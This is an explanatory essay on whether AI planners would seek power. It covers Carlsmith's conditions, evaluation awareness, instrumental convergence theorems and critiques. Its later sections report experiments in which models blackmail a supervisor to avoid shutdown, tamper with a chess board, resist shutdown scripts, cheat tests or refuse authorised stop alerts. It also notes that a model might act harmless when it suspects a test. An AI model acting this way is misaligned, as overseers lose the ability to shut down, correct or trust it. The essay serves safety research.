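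Strategic awareness is also useful for ordinary work. Carlsmith connects it with a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and recognise the available ways of reaching an objective. Companies, armies and political campaigns would all want this from an AI adviser. Garfinkel's example of an autonomous weapon shows how hard it would be to separate the useful part from the dangerous part. Its designers want it to predict that a dead enemy can't fire a gun but not that a dead overseer can't press a button, and the two predictions are much the same. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel added that if planning emerges without anyone designing it, preventing strategic awareness would probably be very hard in some circumstances.

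Carlsmith attributes Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, which he cites for a closely related concept, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The page lists three ways a system could acquire such awareness: its programmers could teach it the facts, it could be general enough to learn them by itself, or it could be good enough at improving itself to become that general. Developers can decide against the first, but the second is a side effect of the generality they want. The page also says that the algorithms of its day were nowhere near being able to reason usefully about the big picture, even if somebody tried to explain it to them, but this is out of date. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith includes awareness among several conditions that an AI system's agency and motives must meet before it would seek power in the way he worries about, and he thinks existing AI agents already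 meet many of them. He expects that effective planners smarter than people will, by default, be able to understand how power could be gained and what it would be good for.

### The poor record of claims about what tasks require

Carlsmith is nevertheless wary of the argument from usefulness. His impression in the 2021 report is that people have often wrongly claimed that AI systems would need some ability for a task because humans use it for that task. It was unclear whether AlphaStar and systems like GPT-3 did any high-level planning, though one might have expected a program to need it to play StarCraft or write complex code. Self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of their surroundings, though one might have expected them to need it. The same reasoning can go wrong for animals, since a squirrel that buries nuts for the winter may not be planning for a shortage.

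This caution most weakens the argument from usefulness, which is the argument Carlsmith gives the most weight. He says he would take substantial comfort from finding that systems without planning and strategic awareness could do the tasks people want done just as well. The caution weakens the argument from text training much less, because that argument is about what a system learns from its training, not what its task requires. A translation system trained on a million newspapers may know how governments fall, even though it doesn't need to know this to translate.

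Developers have some reasons to prefer systems with less strategic awareness. Specialised systems, such as those used in factories, may not need it, and its risks might lead developers to choose other designs. In 2025 Carlsmith still thought it likely that people could get a large amount of useful intellectual work from systems that lack strategic awareness or whose plans don't drive their behaviour. But an engineer could create strategic awareness by connecting such systems. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, the combined system has strategic awareness about the company's long-term earnings even though none of its parts needs to be a strategically aware planner.

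### Knowing what one is and where one is running

Situational awareness is easy to confuse with strategic awareness. It usually means a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, though some writers use it more narrowly for an understanding of the process that trains the system. Arbital's concept combines the two. It includes the system's knowledge that it is an AI running on a computer, which is situational. It also includes the knowledge that the programmers are agents whose behaviour the system can model, and that the complicated world around it is relevant to its goals, which is closer to Carlsmith's idea.

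A system can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A customer service program whose instructions state its name, its version and the company that made it can report all three correctly, but may not know how useful control over the company would be. A text predictor that continues a general's memoirs might predict very accurately what follows a coup without representing that it is a computer program. Answering the question about being switched off requires both kinds, because the system has to know that it runs on a machine people can stop and what would follow if they did or didn't.

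Situational knowledge is much easier to test because the developer knows the correct answers, such as which model is running and when its training data end, and can check the model's replies against them. Nobody knows for certain what would happen if a language model tried to prevent its developers from switching it off. A tester could compare the model's reply with expert opinion, but that would measure agreement with experts, who might be wrong.

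Good replies would also not show that a system meets the part of Carlsmith's definition that concerns planning. Testing whether a system uses its knowledge would require something like the maze with a door, where a change in the facts should change the plan. A tester could give an agent the same long task twice, telling it once that its access to the computer will end an hour after the deadline and once that it will end an hour before. If the plans differ in a way that makes sense, perhaps because the agent does the essential work first or asks for more time, its planning takes account of its own continued operation. That would be evidence that the agent is aware of one modest kind of power and uses that awareness harmlessly.

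If the plans did not differ, the tester would learn much less. The agent might not understand what losing access means, it might understand but fail to connect this with the task, or it might have considered asking for more time and decided against it. These cases would look the same to the tester, but they would call for different precautions.

### Recognising a test

A system's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is a kind of situational knowledge that affects all the other measurements. It requires no understanding of power, since a system could recognize a test from tidy wording, invented company names or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave.

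Testers can't measure how well a model recognizes tests by using tests alone, because a model that labelled every conversation a test would identify every test correctly. Suppose a model sees 100 tests and 100 ordinary conversations, and labels 90 of the tests and 60 of the ordinary conversations as tests. It finds most of the tests, but 40% of the conversations it labels as tests are ordinary ones. A model that labelled 70 of the tests and 10 of the ordinary conversations as tests would miss more tests, but it would be much better at telling the two apart, since only 12.5% of the conversations it labelled as tests would be ordinary ones.

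Results also depend on the testing method. Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the idea, and a model that can answer when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Counting how often a model raises the possibility in its written reasoning avoids this problem, but may give too low a count because written reasoning can omit things that influenced the output. Researchers could also probe the network's internal activity, though as with the rhymes, they would need to back up the findings with interventions.

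Recognising a test also undermines the experiment with the two deadlines. An agent that thinks the scenario is invented has no reason to believe it will lose access to anything, so its plan may stay the same regardless of how well it understands power. And the systems that most concern Carlsmith would have a reason to behave differently under observation. As Garfinkel summarises the argument in his answers to Open Philanthropy, a strategically aware system with bad objectives could probably predict which actions would make its users suspicious, and avoid them. In a test, it might then behave just like a harmless system.

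## Whether planners recognise and act on instrumental incentives

A planner with strategic awareness can see that power would help it reach its goals. It might still do nothing about it. Carlsmith argues that we should expect it to act if three things are true of its situation:

- it is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective;
- gaining or keeping power would promote that objective;
- the model it plans with puts it in a position to recognise this.

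In that case, he says, we should expect power-seeking by default.

His reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these intermediate goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present objectives, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources. Carlsmith suggests "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to lead to an outcome it prefers.

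He presents this as an empirical claim, so a system could in principle meet all three conditions and never seek power. He tried to define planning and awareness strictly enough for the prediction to follow, but people may use the same words for systems that meet only a looser standard. A system's predictions also don't always determine what it does. The chess network, for example, found the right move in its middle layers and then played a different one.

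### From a possible plan to an action

In his February 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. The conditions for power-seeking in the essay amount to four steps, each of which can fail.

An example from his 2021 report is a system that runs an electricity grid and plans to send electricity to only one town. Suppose the engineers who supervise it would stop this as soon as they noticed.

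1. Represent the option. The system's model must include the engineers and predict that they will intervene. If the model covers only cables, power stations and demand, the system cannot see that keeping the engineers away would help.
2. Consider it. The system's search must generate a plan for keeping them away. A system that compares only switch settings will never do so, whatever else it knows.
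3. Rate it highly. The plan must score better than the best plan that leaves the engineers in charge.
4. Carry it out. The system needs the means to do it, and it must stick to the plan. If it turns to a new priority every few minutes, it will undermine its own scheme.

Carlsmith thinks researchers have often neglected the third step. A system may have some use for power and still prefer to do without it. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she likes her job, hates lying and fears prison, she may leave the money alone, even though she could think of many ways to spend it.

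The same calculation for the grid system might look like this. The best plan that leaves the engineers in charge scores 60, shutting them out successfully scores 90, and trying but failing scores 30. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth

90p + 30(1 − p)

This is more than 60 only if p is above one half. If the system also dislikes what it would have to do to the engineers, enough to take 20 points off a successful attempt, p must be above three quarters. If the dislike takes off more than 30 points, the attempt isn't worth making even when success is certain.

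Developers can make power-seeking less attractive by changing the system's options or its motivations. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies prevent both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Short deadlines can also make power-seeking less attractive. Extra computing power may be no use to a system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task, because the system could not obtain and use it in time.

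Much of the classic writing on AI risk makes the third step look easy by imagining a system that could take over the world with little effort and in many ways. Such a system doesn't need to worry about failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a slight preference for the result would be enough to make seeking power rational. Carlsmith considers such a system worryingly plausible, but he thinks it is much less clear that seeking power would be rational for a system that couldn't take over so easily.

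### Why shutdown closes off options

The best-known mathematical argument for instrumental convergence is about shutdown. For example, an agent might be able to either let someone switch it off or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms. It stays off once switched off, and it can stay forever in any room it enters. So there are four final outcomes, and the agent is on in three of them.

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best is one of the three rooms with probability 3/4. An agent that has an accurate model and cares only about where it ends up will therefore avoid the off switch in three cases out of four.

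Now suppose its model leaves out the off switch. The agent expects to end up in one of the rooms whatever happens, so it sees no reason to protect itself. Its goals are the same, and staying on would help it just as much as before, but it cannot recognise this.

The agent's time horizon also matters. If it optimises only for the next step, it compares being switched off with being in the corridor. When the values of those two states come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be better, so the agent avoids the switch only half the time.

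Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from any set of values and consider every way of reassigning them to the states, so they don't have to assume a particular distribution. For example, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The off state gets the 4 in 6 of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

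The proof pairs up the assignments. If an assignment makes being off the best outcome, swapping the off state's value with a room's value produces an assignment that makes that room best. Assignments that make being off best therefore can't outnumber the rest, and they are in the minority when there are several rooms to swap with. The theorem guarantees only that most assignments make it best to stay on, and the figure of 3/4 is specific to this example.

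Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If all rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

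Power in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that an optimal agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, since that would reduce its options. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power takes power away from other agents.

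Their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the whole state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

Neither result depends on how the agent computes its choices. A lookup table containing the optimal policy would avoid the off switch as reliably as an optimal planner would. The theorems therefore support the second part of Carlsmith's conditional, that power would promote many objectives, but not the claim that a planner will recognise this.

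### What counting reward functions leaves out

Thorstad accepts that power would help agents achieve many of their goals, but denies that this makes them likely to pursue it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it.

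He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show this, because a system that resists shutdown need not be trying to take anything from anyone. He also suggests that designers could reverse the theorem's conclusion by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, each standing for something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in which the agent can remain and there are still three rooms, the best of the twelve outcomes lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now go to Dreamland and stay there.

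The probability depends on how we divide up the outcomes, and the theorem doesn't specify how to do that. A sensible agent would arguably value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so Dreamland should count as one outcome, but then we can no longer draw the values independently. If the three rooms are just different places to do the same job, perhaps they should count as one outcome too, and the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

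Thorstad's other main objection is that we can learn little about the values an agent actually has by counting possible values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many bad things he could do to her, and most reassignments of his values would favour one of them, but this hardly makes him likely to do any of them. Garfinkel has similarly pointed out that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but nobody concludes that a car from a factory probably won't work. Turner and colleagues themselves acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice.

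These objections show that the theorem doesn't predict how trained systems behave. They are weaker against the simpler argument that a particular goal, such as finishing a task, gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Developers train agents to complete tasks, not to pursue random goals, and an agent usually can't complete a task once someone has switched it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If the agent also values obedience, its behaviour depends on whether it values obedience more than finishing the task.

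In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training mathematically. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour during training. In a situation unlike any in training, the agent could value the new states in any way, so the same sort of counting suggests it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that real systems don't learn like this. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. This is a good objection to treating all those reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't show which lesson a system will generalise. When asked to shut down in a new situation, a system that has learned to respect people's requests may comply, while one that has learned to overcome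 whatever interrupts its work may treat the request as another obstacle.

Thorstad also points out that a shutdown request gives the system information. If the grid's engineers say that carrying on will cause a disaster, a system that believes them should expect a worse outcome from staying on. If it also cares about their wishes, it has another reason to comply. Both reasons lower its rating of the plan to stay on, even if it knows what staying on would allow it to do.

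### Whether training could remove the plans

Training might also stop a system at the second step. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they see, and this could teach a system never to consider such plans, even if it still plans for a bad objective in other ways. Carlsmith says this would be very good news if it were easy. But he suspects it would be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to use a broad and accurate model of the world for everything else while consistently overlooking power-seeking, one of its most useful options.

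Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people do something similar with murder. Most people rarely consider plans that involve killing someone, perhaps because their upbringing has discouraged it. Carlsmith replied that murder seldom serves a person's objectives, since most people strongly oppose it and would face serious consequences, so it makes sense not to spend time considering it. He expects people for whom murder is often useful, such as a sociopath in a violent and lawless place, to consider it much more often.

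The example partly supports both of them. It shows that a planner can leave out a whole class of plans it understands. But if Carlsmith is right about the reason, training that only stops the system from considering these plans may stop working once the plans become clearly worthwhile. Training that makes the system dislike them should be more robust.

Many people also seem to have little interest in power. Carlsmith thinks this is mostly because of their circumstances. Trying to start a billion-dollar company is a poor use of most people's time, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. To the objection that people seek power only because evolution favoured it, he replies that his argument rests on the usefulness of power rather than on human psychology, and that power is just as useful to a system with a different history. He takes seriously a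 stronger version of the objection, that developers can try to create systems that avoid seeking power, whereas evolution was not trying to produce such creatures.

He also grants that some unintended power-seeking would do little harm. In an example he credits to Garfinkel, a robotic police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions.

Researchers have tried to train agents to rate shutdown differently. In work that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can make the game last longer by pressing a button. The training reward encourages an agent to collect as many coins as it can for whatever length the game turns out to be, while showing no preference between lengths. They measured this lack of preference as

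Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a game of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that always presses the button scores 0, and one that presses it half the time scores 1, the maximum.

The agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coin collection. Thorstad objects that neutrality makes them less useful. If a longer game offers a thousand more coins, a fully neutral agent presses the button only half the time, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent would tend to press it. He thinks developers should find out how serious resistance to shutdown is before they accept less useful agents.

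### Power-seeking without planning

A system might seek power without planning to. Suppose a value-table agent, like the one in the maze with a door, practises many times in the world with the corridor and the off switch. On some runs it enters the corridor and reaches its favourite room, and on others someone switches it off. Its estimate of the value of entering the corridor will rise towards the value of that room. If the room's value is higher than the value of being off, the agent will learn to avoid the switch without predicting what the switch does.

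A system without a world model can learn to avoid being switched off only if this happens to it during training, but a planner with an accurate model could avoid it the first time it came across an off switch.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment may be an example of power-seeking of this kind. The company trained two teams of AI agents in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to build barriers out of blocks, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The hiders then learned to take the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to credit these agents with. They may have learned that such behaviour tends to win, without representing why it does. He adds that the designers were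 not trying to discourage this behaviour and seem to have been looking for something like it.

In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a more general argument that does not mention planning, and credits the researcher Paul Christiano for discussion of it. If a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex situations, and we have reason to think it will also do so in a new situation where power would help, we should expect it to seek power there. The argument depends heavily on whether the ability carries over to the new situation. It is weaker if developers trained the system to bring about the outcome without any visible power-seeking, because the system might also avoid seeking power in the new situation. Carlsmith wonders whether a general enough ability to bring about an outcome would in practice require something like planning and strategic awareness.

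Training could also lead a system to value power for its own sake, if having power coincided with success often enough. Such a system might seek power even when power didn't help it achieve anything else. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but focuses on power as a means to other goals.

### Blackmail and chess

When a language model resists shutdown in an experiment, it may have recognised that staying on would serve its goal. But it may instead be imitating the AI systems in its training text, which includes a lot of fiction about machines that refuse to be shut down. Or it may be continuing its task because nobody has made it clear that it should stop.

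If the model recognises an incentive, its resistance should depend on how useful staying on would be. If it is only persisting, clear instructions to stop should be enough to end the resistance. If it is imitating, its resistance should depend heavily on how closely the scenario resembles a familiar story.

Anthropic reported the most famous of these experiments when it released Claude 4 in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

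To do this, the model had to connect facts from two different emails and produce a threat that would work only because of how the supervisor would react. That looks like all four steps of the argument. But the emails also contain all the elements of a blackmail story, and a model that imitates people in stories would imitate their motives too. Even a version without the shutdown might not show whether the model was acting on incentives or imitating a character, since a fictional character with nothing to gain wouldn't resort to blackmail either. A scenario that doesn't resemble any well-known story would be better evidence.

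*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming to earlier attempts to teach language to apes, mentions an experiment in which AI agents played chess against the much stronger program Stockfish. The agents occasionally changed the position on the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them that they couldn't win by normal play. This suggests that they responded to how useful cheating would be. But they gained power over only one game, and they used it to win, as the researchers had asked. The experiment is good evidence that a model can find an unintended means to an end, but it provides little evidence about whether the model wants control over anything beyond the task.

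### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to shutdown more systematically. Thorstad reports that they gave thirteen language models maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

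When given no instructions about whether to allow the shutdown, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted it between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was also told to comply even if shutdown interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

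The high initial rates are not very surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that shutdown mattered except as an interruption. One sentence cut the rates to almost nothing in two of the three models, which suggests that those two were mostly persisting with the task. Grok 4 is harder to explain this way, though Thorstad notes that researchers already considered it unusually risky.

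An interpretability team at Google DeepMind further clarified the strengthened shutdown request by telling three leading models that they could shut themselves down by asking for the next problem. None of them resisted, even when the team added that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

The result when the models were given the reason is more informative. If they had been trying to preserve themselves, learning that the shutdown would be permanent should have made them resist more. Instead, it seems to have helped them understand what the researchers wanted. The models might have behaved well because they suspected a test, but then it would be odd for them not to have suspected one under the vaguer instructions.

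Thorstad concludes that these results show a need for clear shutdown requests but are poor evidence that models would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. This seems right, but unclear instructions are common in real life, and an agent that keeps working unless told exactly how and why to stop could do a lot of damage, whatever its reasons.

### An AI system administrator

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven language models for power-seeking in *SysAdmin*. They put the models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them routine jobs, such as configuring a service or creating a user account. They counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required.

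Each model did ten tasks in a row in a single conversation, and repeated this ten times under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, the instructions said that the developers would terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In two, they said that someone would review its work for shortcuts. There were 2,800 tasks in all, 700 per condition. Another language model judged the results.

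| Condition | Tasks the judge flagged, out of 700 |
|---|---|
| No threat, no mention of review | 14 |
| Threat of termination only | 7 |
| Mention of review only | 15 |
| Both | 15 |

People then checked the 51 flagged tasks and agreed with the judge on 40 of them. After correction, rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. As a control, the researchers explicitly instructed one model to acquire privileges and persist despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

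The control shows that the judge could detect blatant power-seeking, but not that it would detect subtler cases. The researchers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, agreed with every verdict in the sample, and assumed that the rest were right. They also told the judge not to flag some unnecessary uses of administrator privileges if these were standard practice. The true rates could therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones.

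The threat of termination did not make the models seek power more often, as it should have if they had seen power as a way to avoid it. With so few cases, though, only a large effect would have shown up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest corrected rate, was probably confused much of the time. It had access to the names of upcoming tasks and would start on them before being asked, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination rather than strategy. Starting tasks early in this way is neither imitation nor recognition of an instrumental incentive, which suggests that some of the 5.6% wasn't power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense.

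Persistence seems to explain more of the misbehaviour. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks on which models took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those they finished in five turns or fewer. The best-behaved model, Grok 4 Fast, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition, while GPT-5.2, which was much more inclined to cheat on the tests, reached 75%.

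Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of recognition. After finishing a task, it often compared its pass rate with the 70% threshold. If the rate was too low, it went back to repair earlier failures and wrote that it was doing so to get above the threshold. It did this much more often when the instructions included the threat, so its behaviour responded to an incentive to survive. That is better evidence than its written reasoning alone, since a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones. But it only tried to do more of its assigned work, and never tried to give itself more privileges or hide what it was doing. By Carlsmith's standards, it recognised an instrumental incentive, and the result was harmless because the easiest way to stay on was to do the job well.

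Several models also refused to stop work when the researchers sent a security alert with the correct authorisation code. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. Opus 4.6 argued that a real alert would have come through the system's own channel and that an impostor could have copied the code. The researchers could not use that channel during a conversation, so its suspicion was mistaken but not unreasonable. Developers want models to refuse instructions from impostors, and this caution looks the same as resistance to shutdown in this test. Grok 4 may be different, because it dismissed the alerts as attempted manipulation about twice as often when it was under threat of termination.

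### What the experiments did not vary

The shutdown and system administration experiments tested finished models from different companies. Azarm and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to misbehave in similar ways, which suggests that something about how a company builds its models affects this behaviour. But the families differ in data, size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether any particular training method makes a model more likely to seek power.

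These experiments also changed the models' incentives and instructions, but not how much they planned. Azarm and colleagues ran each model at its default level of reasoning, and they intend to test whether power-seeking changes with reasoning effort. That would test Carlsmith's concern more directly. If a model with the same weights and instructions sought power more often when it had longer to think, and only when power would help with its task, planning would be the most likely explanation. If the rate stayed the same, habits from training would be a more plausible explanation. The rate could also fall, since a model with more time to think might work out what its instructions meant.
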